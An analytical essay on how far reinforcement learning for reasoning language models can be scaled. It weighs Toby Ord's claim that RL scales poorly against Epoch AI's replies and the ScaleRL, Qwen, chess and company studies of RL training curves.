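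Cursor, a smaller company that makes a code editor, seems to have spent more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on a marketing blog, reports that Cursor disclosed this. Cursor had scaled up RL twentyfold on the same base model. The ratio alone doesn't show that the RL run was large by frontier standards, since RL can exceed pre-training without using much compute if the base model is small. The article also claims that RL compute has overtaken pre-training compute across the leading companies, but one of its examples, DeepSeek-R1, is a bad one, because R1's RL stage used only a few per cent of the chip-hours that V3's pre-training did.

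### What could change the forecast

RL might stall before it reaches the budget limit. Josh You pointed out that developers need problems that are difficult, varied and suitable for RL, and that these may be hard to find, write or generate in sufficient numbers. R1-Zero's training went through its set of problems 1.6 times. With a hundred times as many attempts, and still 16 per problem on each pass, it would have gone through them 160 times. DeepSeek could instead have made more attempts at each problem per pass, but a model learns nothing more from a problem it always solves. Nvidia threw out any problem that a smaller model in the same family solved at least three quarters of the time, so fewer problems remain useful as models improve.

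The estimates leave out the cost of research. A developer has to run many experiments to find out which problems and kinds of reward work, and Josh You noted that these might cost far more than the main run. Denain and Wu later measured this overhead for AI development as a whole. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and for 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The error bars are wide, and the figures don't isolate research on RL. But if the experiments have to grow with the main run, a company will reach the limit of its budget sooner than the table suggests.

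OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to final training runs. It could have moved chips from experiments to one very large run, which might have increased training compute by close to another factor of ten. That would also be a one-time gain, and it would set back the next model if that model depends on the experiments.

The most serious complication for this view is that better methods and data could keep progress fast after compute growth slows. Josh You acknowledged that they might have produced most of the improvement in reasoning models so far. o1 is a good precedent, since Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o to a new training method rather than to much more training compute.

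Better methods might make each unit of compute four times as effective every year, which is roughly what Amodei guessed for all such improvements together. The combined gain would then be 3.6 orders of magnitude a year when RL compute grows a thousandfold annually, and 1.2 when it grows fourfold. Progress along the curve would slow to a third of its earlier speed, instead of the fifth implied by compute growth alone. To prevent any slowdown, methods would have to improve about a thousandfold a year.

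Josh You forecast compute and performance separately. If RL compute kept growing at the o3 pace, its growth would have to slow, perhaps within a year. Progress in reasoning models "may slow down" afterwards. Some press coverage blurred this distinction. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) presented a conditional limit on compute as a firm prediction about innovation, although the article itself quoted the original wording. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* described both the tenfold and the fourfold figures as growth in compute. Neither figure measures how fast models improve. For example, o3 had ten times o1's RL compute and scored 13 to 22 points higher on the AIME.

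## The view that reinforcement learning scales poorly and longer thinking does most of the work

Josh You asked how long companies could keep increasing RL compute tenfold every few months. In a series of essays in the autumn of 2025, Toby Ord argued that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer chains of thought, which raise the cost of every answer. He also argued that RL compute has to grow far more than inference compute to raise a score by the same amount. If he is right, companies face poor returns on each further tenfold increase in RL compute once it becomes expensive, in addition to slower growth.

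### Separating training from longer answers

Finding out where the gains came from requires comparing a reasoning model with the model it started from. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. He assumed it started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI had run both models on several benchmarks and recorded how many tokens they generated.

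Ord plotted scores against the logarithm of answer length. The results for 3.7 Sonnet at different lengths lay close to a straight line, and the single point for 3.5 Sonnet lay slightly below it. He took the vertical gap between that point and the line as the gain from training, because it compares the two models at the same answer length. The rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
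|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Gaining the 28 points on MATH required answers up to 30 times as long, and gaining the 15 points on GPQA Diamond required more than ten times the compute per answer. The split between training and longer answers is least reliable for Mock AIME, because scores there came close to the maximum, where a straight-line trend can't continue. Ord tried S-shaped curves instead and found that longer answers still contributed much more than training.

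If Anthropic also improved 3.7 Sonnet in other ways, the gain at the same length includes those improvements, and the part due to RL is even smaller. But the comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, at the start of reasoning training. Ord wanted to compare successive generations of reasoning models to see how ten times more RL shifts the line, but outsiders can't separate the effect of RL from that of other changes between releases.

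Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped models by the half-year of their release. After the first generation, newer models kept scoring higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they could use more tokens before their scores levelled off. The gain per extra token showed no consistent trend. The data don't show how much of the improvement at a fixed number of tokens came from RL.

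### Why Epoch AI found an even split

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had compared the same two Claude models and attributed more of the improvement to training. They measured improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pre-training compute would have had to grow to produce the same improvement.

Ho and Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute a non-reasoning model would need to match a reasoning model's benchmark score. They fitted a sigmoid to the scores of a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, against their pre-training compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score and divided it by the non-reasoning model's compute. On GPQA Diamond, they found that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning setting). But they thought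 the reasoning models had most likely taken less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

The estimates for Claude ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. They may be too low, because newer models in a family benefit from better methods as well as more compute. The fitted curve therefore overstates the effect of compute alone and understates how much more compute would be needed to match the reasoning model.

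Ho and Berg compared 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and found that reasoning training and extended thinking contributed about equally to the gain. Because the two contributions multiply, each accounts for a factor of about 3.2 in a tenfold gain.

Ho and Berg disagree with Ord mainly about how to count the gains from longer answers. Even with extended thinking switched off, 3.7 Sonnet writes answers two to three times as long as 3.5 Sonnet's. Ho and Berg noted this but attributed the whole improvement without extended thinking to training, while Ord attributed the part that came from the extra length to inference.

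His MATH figures show how much this choice matters. A thirtyfold increase in length adds 28 points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase, so making answers two to three times as long adds 6 to 9 points. Adding those to the 6 points that Ord credits to training raises training's share of the gain from 18% to between 34% and 44%, which is close to Ho and Berg's estimate of half. Some of the remaining difference comes from units, because Ord counts percentage points, while a compute-equivalent gain gives extra weight to points near the top or bottom of the sigmoid, where the curve is flat and each point takes more compute.

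Neither split shows what would have happened without RL. Ord's method applies the training first and the extra length second. The opposite order would give 3.5 Sonnet thirty times as many tokens before any RL. If the extra tokens barely improved its results, almost the whole improvement would depend on RL. The failed attempt to reward longer responses in a small visual model suggests that length helps little without the right training.

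Ord agrees that RL makes long chains of thought useful. His 82% is best read as the share of the gain that requires extra compute every time someone uses the model, not as the share a company could keep if it skipped RL.

### Half the slope

To estimate what more RL would add, Ord compared the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts. On the inference chart, 100 times more compute raises the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. On the RL chart, 100 times more compute raises it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points per tenfold increase. He treated the second slope as half the first, so for an equal gain

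30 × log₁₀(inference multiple) = 15 × log₁₀(RL multiple)

which gives

inference multiple = √(RL multiple)

To raise a score from 20% to 80%, a company needs 100 times more inference compute or 10,000 times more RL compute. Ten times more RL compute therefore improves performance about as much as making answers three times as long.

The o3 chart covers a longer range. Across four orders of magnitude of RL compute, from early o1 to the final o3, the score rises from about 26% to 88%. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, so a 60-point gain would take about 7,400 times more compute. Using the unrounded slope of the o1 chart, the same gain would take about 4,300 times more. Ord's rounded figure of 10,000 is higher than both estimates, but they are close enough to it to support his rule for the AIME.

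The evidence for other tests is weaker because OpenAI has not published RL training curves for them. Ord found that o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the square-root rule predicts for ten times more RL. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but the comparison can't confirm the rule because OpenAI did not disclose how much RL compute GPT-5 used. A smaller increase with a steeper slope would fit equally well.

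Ord had more evidence for the rate at which scores rise with inference compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved at nearly the same rate on another AIME benchmark, and so did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's puzzle benchmark. But he also found combinations of model and test where scores levelled off below 80% or rose more slowly.

RL might scale even worse than the rule implies. If o1's answers got longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, then part of the rise on OpenAI's RL chart came from extra inference compute, and training alone added less than 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute.

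### The price of the next tenfold increase

Poor returns didn't matter while RL used very little compute. Suppose RL takes r times as much compute as pre-training. Increasing RL tenfold then multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

In Ord's example, if the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 took it from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, it made training only about 1.1 times as expensive. Getting the same benefit from longer answers would have tripled the cost of running the model. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase in RL makes training 5.5 times as expensive.

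Ord's rule also implies when more RL is still cheaper than making every answer 3.2 times as long, which adds 2.2 times the model's existing deployment bill. The last column below gives the deployment bill at which the two options cost the same, assuming that a unit of compute has the same price in training and deployment.

| RL compute before and after (pre-training = 1) | Total training compute multiplied by | Break-even deployment bill (pre-training = 1) |
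|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 10 to 100 | 9.2 | 42 |

If a company expects to spend more than about four times as much on running a model as on pre-training it, increasing RL from 1 to 10 times the cost of pre-training is a better use of money than tripling the length of every answer. Ord wrote that leading developers already spent more on deployment than on training, so this increase may make sense for a popular model. The next increase, from 10 to 100 times, would require deployment spending of 42 times the cost of pre-training.

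In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, from another tenfold increase in RL, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a revised version from November, allowed for "another jump or two" from increases of 10 or 100 times. The revised estimate fits the table better, at least for companies with very many users.

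### From the AIME to a GPT generation

Ord's most dramatic figure is that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to give a boost the size of a GPT generation. He chained three estimates together:

100× pre-training ≈ 1,000× inference ≈ 1,000² = 1,000,000× RL

The figure of 100 comes from the growth in pre-training compute at each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. This is a reasonable approximation, but it leaves out each generation's improvements in methods. Scaling up RL would therefore have to achieve even more to match the whole difference between, say, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

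The figure of 1,000 is harder to defend. One of Ord's two sources is *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studies about 200 versions of AlphaZero trained to play the board game Hex. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about 15 times less search. A hundredfold increase in training compute therefore has the same effect as increasing inference compute by a factor of about 225 (15²), well short of 1,000.

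In Ord's other source, *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated that developers could cut training compute by a factor of about 100 by using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute on tasks that involve sequential reasoning or divide into easier parts. Ord's 1,000 is the top of that range. The rate also varied with the technique and with how good the system already was. In Hex, it almost reversed close to perfect play, where cutting search by a factor of about 13 took 40 times more training.

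Earlier in 2025, Ord had used a wider range. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says that increasing inference compute tenfold often has the same effect as increasing pre-training compute by 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude. At that rate, matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take 100 to 10,000 times more inference.

Ruiloba Portilla's newer estimate, based on reasoning models, doesn't match his own example. He estimated that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, which would make a hundredfold increase in training equivalent to about 630 times more inference. In his example, one group of models used 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, and a group with a tenth of the training compute used 1.6 million. Those counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, so the equivalent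 for a hundredfold increase in training is closer to 210 times more inference.

| Basis for the exchange rate | Inference equal to 100× pre-training | RL equal to 100× pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| The figure in Ord's argument | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Hex | 225× | 51,000× |
| Sequential reasoning tasks, 2023 | 100× to 1,000× | 10,000× to 1,000,000× |
| Ord's earlier range | 100× to 10,000× | 10,000× to 100,000,000× |
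| GPQA Diamond, stated rate | 630× | 400,000× |
| GPQA Diamond, token counts | 210× | 43,000× |

The last column squares the one before it, which magnifies any error in the exchange rate. Replacing 1,000 with 225 changes the inference estimate by a factor of about four and the RL estimate by a factor of 20. The squaring also applies a ratio of slopes from school mathematics to exchange rates from other tasks. It assumes that longer answers can always substitute for training, but Ruiloba Portilla found that every group of models stopped improving beyond some number of tokens.

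Ord's practical conclusion depends little on his exact number. If total training compute grows fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years, a 51,000-fold increase takes almost eight, and a hundredfold increase takes a little over three. On every row of the table, RL compute alone would take more than six years to bring a boost the size of a GPT generation. That conclusion fails only if RL's slope can be much steeper than the one on the o1 charts.

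Ord estimates that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his rule, that growth produced roughly one GPT generation of improvement. Another millionfold increase would raise the cost of training about a millionfold. He calculated that for Grok 4 this would mean replacing each of xAI's 200,000 chips with five data centres.

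### One bit per attempt

Ord also had a theoretical reason to expect little from RL. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), written shortly before the slope argument, compares how much information a model receives in each kind of training.

In pre-training, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, because that is how many it takes to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. A model that already knows how common each token is can learn about 11 bits per token, and one that can predict most of the text learns about 3. As a rough check, Ord assumed that GPT-4 had 10¹² parameters that together store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it trained on 10¹³ tokens, which also comes to 3 bits per token.

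In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, a model receives at most one bit of information per attempt. It receives the full bit only if it had an even chance of success, because the result is then hardest to predict. If it succeeds 5% of the time, the average falls to 0.29 bits. Ord assumed more than 10,000 tokens per attempt for models of o1's generation, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is below a millionth of a bit per token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes RL as doubly inefficient, because generating the attempts also uses the chips poorly.

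These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord acknowledged. A reward for partial success would carry more information. A bit about whether a solution works may also be more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment.

R1-Zero shows that the number of bits a model learns from doesn't predict its gain on a benchmark. Its 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits about whether its answers were right, which is less than a megabyte. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 44 trillion bits at 3 bits per token. RL therefore supplied less than a millionth as much information, yet the AIME score rose by 62 points.

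One critic pointed out to Ord that the argument also doesn't explain the slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pre-training for the same gain, its curve would lie further to the right on a logarithmic axis but would be just as steep. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on. Ord accepted the correction and said he had meant only a qualitative connection.

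Growing answers could account for a slope that is half as steep. Ord noted that R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over some 8,000 steps, and that the growth was roughly linear. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, n, then so does the compute for each step, and the total grows as n². Therefore

log n = ½ log C

and 100 times more compute, C, allows only ten times more steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute as it would with answers of constant length.

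This explanation suggests that developers could reduce the problem by limiting the length of attempts during training. The same critic also expected better data to help, since a model gains less on a benchmark when it overfits to a narrow set of training problems. He guessed that 100 times more pre-training would be worth between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL, which is much less than a million but still means that RL scales poorly compared with pre-training.

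### How much rests on a few points

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) is the fullest published reply to Ord. It agrees that when a model can solve a task at all, longer thinking is often a more efficient way to improve than more RL, and that much of RL's benefit comes from making long answers useful. But it treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with unlabelled compute axes.

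Ord's revised paper from November had already dealt with part of the objection about the axes. It reproduces a version of the o1 charts with relative compute labels, which confirm that both charts cover about a factor of 100 in compute. A slope on a logarithmic axis depends only on ratios, so the missing FLOP figures don't affect it. The small number of data points is a more serious weakness. Both RL charts come from one company and one mathematics competition, and the o3 chart also includes o1's training.

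Epoch AI also points out that the slope depends on the algorithm. It cites an RL scaling study in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI's slope doubled, RL would scale as well as inference on the AIME. The 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold, and a GPT generation would take 1,000 times more RL compute instead of a million times more.

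That would overturn Ord's conclusion, but the comparison doesn't show that such a doubling is available. The study used much less compute than o1 or o3 did, and OpenAI has not disclosed its algorithm. If OpenAI was already using something better than GRPO, it had less to gain. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI probably had room to improve, because RL was such a small part of the total cost that there was little reason to make it efficient. Since then, developers have built better and more varied training problems.

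Ord inferred from the similar performance of other companies' models that nobody was getting much better returns from RL. Similar performance is weak evidence for this, because two models can have similar scores after very different amounts of RL, and companies rarely publish those amounts.

Critics also objected that if the square-root rule held everywhere, a version of Grok 4 with 10,000 times less RL could match the final model by thinking 100 times longer. They thought this implausible because RL raises the level at which longer thinking stops helping. Epoch AI likewise says that RL lets a model solve some tasks that the earlier model couldn't solve with any amount of inference compute. The rule therefore works best for tasks that both models can sometimes solve, and it undervalues RL on tasks that only the more heavily trained model can do.

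Ord replied that this supported his main point. The new abilities depend on longer chains of thought, so a company that pays for the RL must also pay for the extra inference whenever someone uses them. He doubted that customers would accept the cost. Many people pay a little under a dollar a day for a subscription, and a thousandfold increase in inference would raise that to nearly a thousand dollars a day. One critic answered that customers would pay much more for models that can complete longer and more valuable tasks. Ord thought that possible for some industrial uses, such as programming, but unlikely for most consumers. Epoch AI expects the extra cost to be temporary, because the price of reaching a given level of capability has been falling quickly.

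Ord also softened his conclusion. In October he wrote that "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". He later said that this sounded stronger than he intended, and the revised paper says "may be losing". He expected AI progress to slow, but his main claim was the narrower one that more compute would contribute less to progress than before, unless someone found a new way to scale or greatly improved the current one.

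## Whether gains from reinforcement learning can be predicted

Ord estimated RL's slope from a few points on charts that OpenAI published after training ended. A harder test of a scaling law is to fit it to the first part of a training run, forecast the rest, and then continue the run. Researchers at Meta and several universities published a large test of this kind in October 2025, and other groups published similar tests in 2026.

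### The ScaleRL forecast

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. After every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times, and the average share of correct attempts was its pass rate. They described the pass rate with a sigmoid:

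R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute spent so far, and R(C) is the pass rate after spending it. R₀ is the pass rate at the start of RL, and A is the ceiling, which the model approaches but never reaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, since the denominator is 2 when C equals Cmid. The exponent B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. Moving from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times when B is 1 and 9 times when B is 2. The constants are specific to the model, the set of training problems and the training method.

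The main forecast was for ScaleRL, a training recipe the researchers assembled from existing methods. They used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps, and fitted the sigmoid to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours. Their fits generally leave out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the earliest results made the curve less stable. The pass rates in the second half of the run were close to the extrapolated curve. Extrapolation also worked for a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, where a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. These runs were very large by academic standards. According to the paper, DeepSeek's RL training of R1-Zero also took 100,000 GPU-hours, though on older chips.

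This is good evidence that a long RL run can follow a curve fitted halfway through. But the forecasts covered a doubling of compute in one case and nearly a tripling in the other, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on the 2024 AIME also rose steadily during the runs, which suggests that the gains carried over to other mathematics. In runs with small batches (fewer problems per training step), however, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept improving. An accurate forecast of the pass rate can therefore be a poor guide to scores on other benchmarks.

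### Why the ceiling is hard to see early

Suppose an imaginary model starts at a pass rate of 0.25, with a ceiling of 0.61, an exponent of 1 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours. Its pass rate after 2,000 GPU-hours is

0.25 + 0.36 / 2 = 0.43

and after 4,000 it is

0.25 + 0.36 / 1.5 = 0.49

A straight line drawn through only these two results on a logarithmic axis rises by 0.06 with every doubling of compute. After four more doublings, at 64,000 GPU-hours, the line predicts 0.73, which is well above the ceiling, while the true curve gives 0.60.

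Other sigmoids pass through the same two points, so choosing a sigmoid instead of a line doesn't solve the problem. One has a ceiling of 0.80, an exponent of 0.67 and a midpoint of about 5,900 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | True curve (ceiling 0.61) | Straight line | Another sigmoid (ceiling 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 8,000 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
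| 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 32,000 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 64,000 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

After one more doubling, to 8,000 GPU-hours, all three forecasts are within 0.02 of each other. The fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02 either way across three repeats of ScaleRL, so a run of 8,000 GPU-hours probably couldn't show which forecast was right. The second sigmoid stays close to the straight line far beyond that point.

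The forecast for the 100,000-hour run was better supported because its fit covered a much wider range, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, a 33-fold increase in compute. On the imaginary model's true curve, the doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours adds 0.06, while the doubling from 25,000 to 50,000 adds only 0.013. The curve therefore bends visibly before the forecast begins, but a company that stops at the first doubling can't see this.

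### Choices that move the ceiling

Before the long run, the researchers changed one part of a baseline recipe at a time and fitted a new curve to each variant. Some changes raised or lowered the fitted ceiling, while others mostly changed how fast the model approached it.

The most striking change was computing the last layer of the model with more precise 32-bit numbers, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In this kind of RL, some chips generate the attempts and others compute the updates to the model. The two groups run different software, so rounding gives the same token slightly different probabilities in each. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so the rounding errors distort the update. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer reduced the mismatch.

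A different loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also raised the ceiling by a large margin. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling too, but the model improved more slowly at first and reached a higher pass rate only with enough compute. Larger batches had a similar effect. A team that chose an answer length or batch size after a short trial could therefore have picked the worse option.

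When the generating chips kept working while the others trained, the main gain was speed, because fewer chips sat idle. The method of scaling the advantages made little difference. The paper lists the selection of problems among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in its own experiment the ceiling was higher when training dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

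Better arithmetic doesn't always help as much as the jump from 0.52 to 0.61 suggests. After combining all their preferred choices, the researchers removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most variants reached similar ceilings, and the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped Scout. Going back to the older loss function mainly slowed learning, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. By the formula, compute must then grow about 12-fold, rather than about 9-fold, to go from 10% to 90% of the gain. The first comparisons began with runs of only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, so some of their ceilings may be as loosely determined as the one in the imaginary example.

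Predictability also depended on the recipe. Some variants became unstable in longer training runs, and extrapolation worked best for the stable ones. The study therefore shows that RL results can follow a curve with a suitable recipe, but not that they do so in general.

### Predicting a larger model

ScaleRL's formula has to be fitted again for every model. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried to predict how the curve changes with model size. They used Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and a shared architecture. They trained these models by RL on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and measured the share of 500 held-out problems that each one got wrong. They call this share the test loss, L, and model it as

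log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

where N is the number of parameters, C is RL compute and E sets the height of the line. The learning efficiency, k, is the rate at which the errors shrink, and it depends on model size:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N₀ / N)

A model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum efficiency, Kmax, and a model with 9N₀ parameters has 90% of it. Increasing model size beyond that therefore adds little to the rate of learning.

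If k is 0.1, for example, ten times more compute cuts the errors by 21%. A model that gets 50% of the problems wrong would get 40% wrong after one tenfold increase and 32% after the next. Its accuracy rises by ten percentage points and then by eight, so the returns in accuracy fall even under this "log-linear" law. The law is a straight line only when the errors are also plotted on a logarithmic scale.

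Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict closely how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. They could also predict the later part of a model's training from its early steps. Larger models usually performed better with the same compute, but efficiency improved little beyond 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because each of its training steps took less compute and it could take more of them.

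The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, about as well, but with different constants. The largest Llama model peaked at about 50% on the held-out problems, while the largest Qwen model reached about 59%. A researcher who had studied only Qwen could have predicted that Llama's errors would fall along a straight line, but would have been wrong about how many errors there would be.

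Under this formula, errors shrink towards zero with enough compute, whereas ScaleRL's best curve levels off at a pass rate of 0.61. The two groups trained different models on different problems, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Each formula fits its own data very well, but that is no reason to trust what either implies about unlimited compute.

The study is also relevant to Josh You's concern that developers might run short of suitable problems. With the total amount of training held fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm. At 100 times, the model overfitted, improving on the training problems at the expense of new ones. Developers can therefore get much more training from the same problems by repeating them, but a company that wants several more tenfold increases in RL would still need new problems.

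### Predicting the effect of a better base model

The Qwen models all came from one generation of pre-training. A company's next generation will usually have a better base model, and it would help to predict how much more RL can improve it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, because it was practical to repeat both pre-training and RL many times.

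Researchers pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in chess games that people had played online. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, as a kind of chain of thought. Finally, they trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding them only if every move in the solution was right. They tried 36 combinations of pre-training and RL.

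Most of their runs were too short to show where the scores would level off, so they didn't try to estimate a ceiling. They used the straight-line approximation instead:

R(C) = Rref + S × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ Cref)

Here Rref is the score at a chosen amount of RL compute, Cref, and S is the slope, the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Pre-training predicts both. Models with a lower pre-training loss had higher scores after RL, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. Models pre-trained on more tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between S and the logarithm of the token count. Model size had a smaller effect on S.

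In chess, a better base model starts higher and also gains more from each tenfold increase in RL. That supports Clark's expectation that the two kinds of scaling would add to each other. It also means that Ord's estimate of the slope might not hold for later base models. However, a slope describes only the range where it was measured. On easy puzzles, the strongest models had lower slopes because they were already close to the maximum.

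Shen and colleagues combined their law with the pre-training law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which predicts pre-training loss from the number of parameters and tokens. They could then estimate the result of a whole training plan without carrying it out, and work out how best to divide a budget between pre-training and RL. The best share for RL grew with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These estimates agreed well with the best results among the models they had trained.

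In a smaller mathematics experiment, the researchers took 14 snapshots of a 1-billion-parameter language model during pre-training, after between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and ran RL from each. Later snapshots again scored higher and improved faster. These results are the closest thing to a published law for the next generation of models, but the largest RL budget in the chess fits, about 10²⁰ FLOP, is a millionth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest training runs had passed by 2025. A chess puzzle also has one correct line of moves, while a company has to choose among thousands of kinds of task.

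### Testing forecasts outside the training problems

Cheng and colleagues asked whether a curve could predict benchmark scores, including those in fields the training hadn't covered. They started two RL runs from the same base model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. One used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line to the benchmark scores up to step 200, then continued each run to step 350. At step 350, each run had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200 but taken only 1.75 times as many steps, so the later steps must have used more compute on average.

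The forecasts held up well in mathematics but were less reliable in programming and planning, and scores on individual benchmarks strayed from their curves more than the average did. ScaleRL and Tan's study had both forecast performance on held-out problems from the training collection, which is an easier test, and these results suggest that some of their success came from that choice.

A modest change in the training problems also changed which formula better predicted later scores. With mathematics alone, scores stayed closer to the straight line, but when programming problems were added, improvement slowed and the line overshot by more and more. The sigmoid then gave the better forecast of the average score and of several individual tests. Nobody could have known this at step 200, when the two formulas fitted almost equally well.

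The paper offers a mathematical reason for the close match. In its simplified model, RL makes a language model more likely to choose a strategy that works, and scores improve as the probability of choosing one rises. If the probability rises from a to b during the fitted period, either formula can match the scores with an error no larger than a constant times

(b − a)²

The square makes the error small for short stretches. The researchers calculated that the error stays below 1% even if the probability changes by 30 percentage points. The proof assumes a single training problem and several other simplifications, so it doesn't show that real training works this way.

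### The companies' own curves

In 2026, Meta and Microsoft published RL curves for models much larger than most academic groups can train. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) has two plots of performance against RL compute, measured in training steps. In the first, pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rise log-linearly. In the second, accuracy on tasks the model did not see in training also rises smoothly. Meta describes the gains as predictable.

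As with R1-Zero, though, the number of training steps is only a rough measure of compute. Meta penalised long thinking during training. On some tests, including the AIME, Muse Spark first improved by writing longer answers, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again. A line that is straight when plotted against steps may therefore not be straight when plotted against FLOP. The second plot is better evidence than the first that the model learned something general. Neither plot tests whether the gains could have been predicted, because neither compares a forecast from the early steps with the later results, as the ScaleRL experiment did.

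Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) plots pass@1 against RL training progress for a set of hard programming-contest problems, the 2025 AIME, and the software engineering test SWE-bench Verified. The company describes the three curves as log-linear climbs "over many thousands of steps".

A more detailed chart in the same document shows that the mathematics and contest curves each join several runs together. Early in the project, training sometimes collapsed because of small numerical errors. The team then took solutions the model had found during RL, fine-tuned a fresh base model on about a million of them, and resumed RL from there. It used the same procedure to move to a better base model when one became available. It also raised the maximum answer length in stages, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

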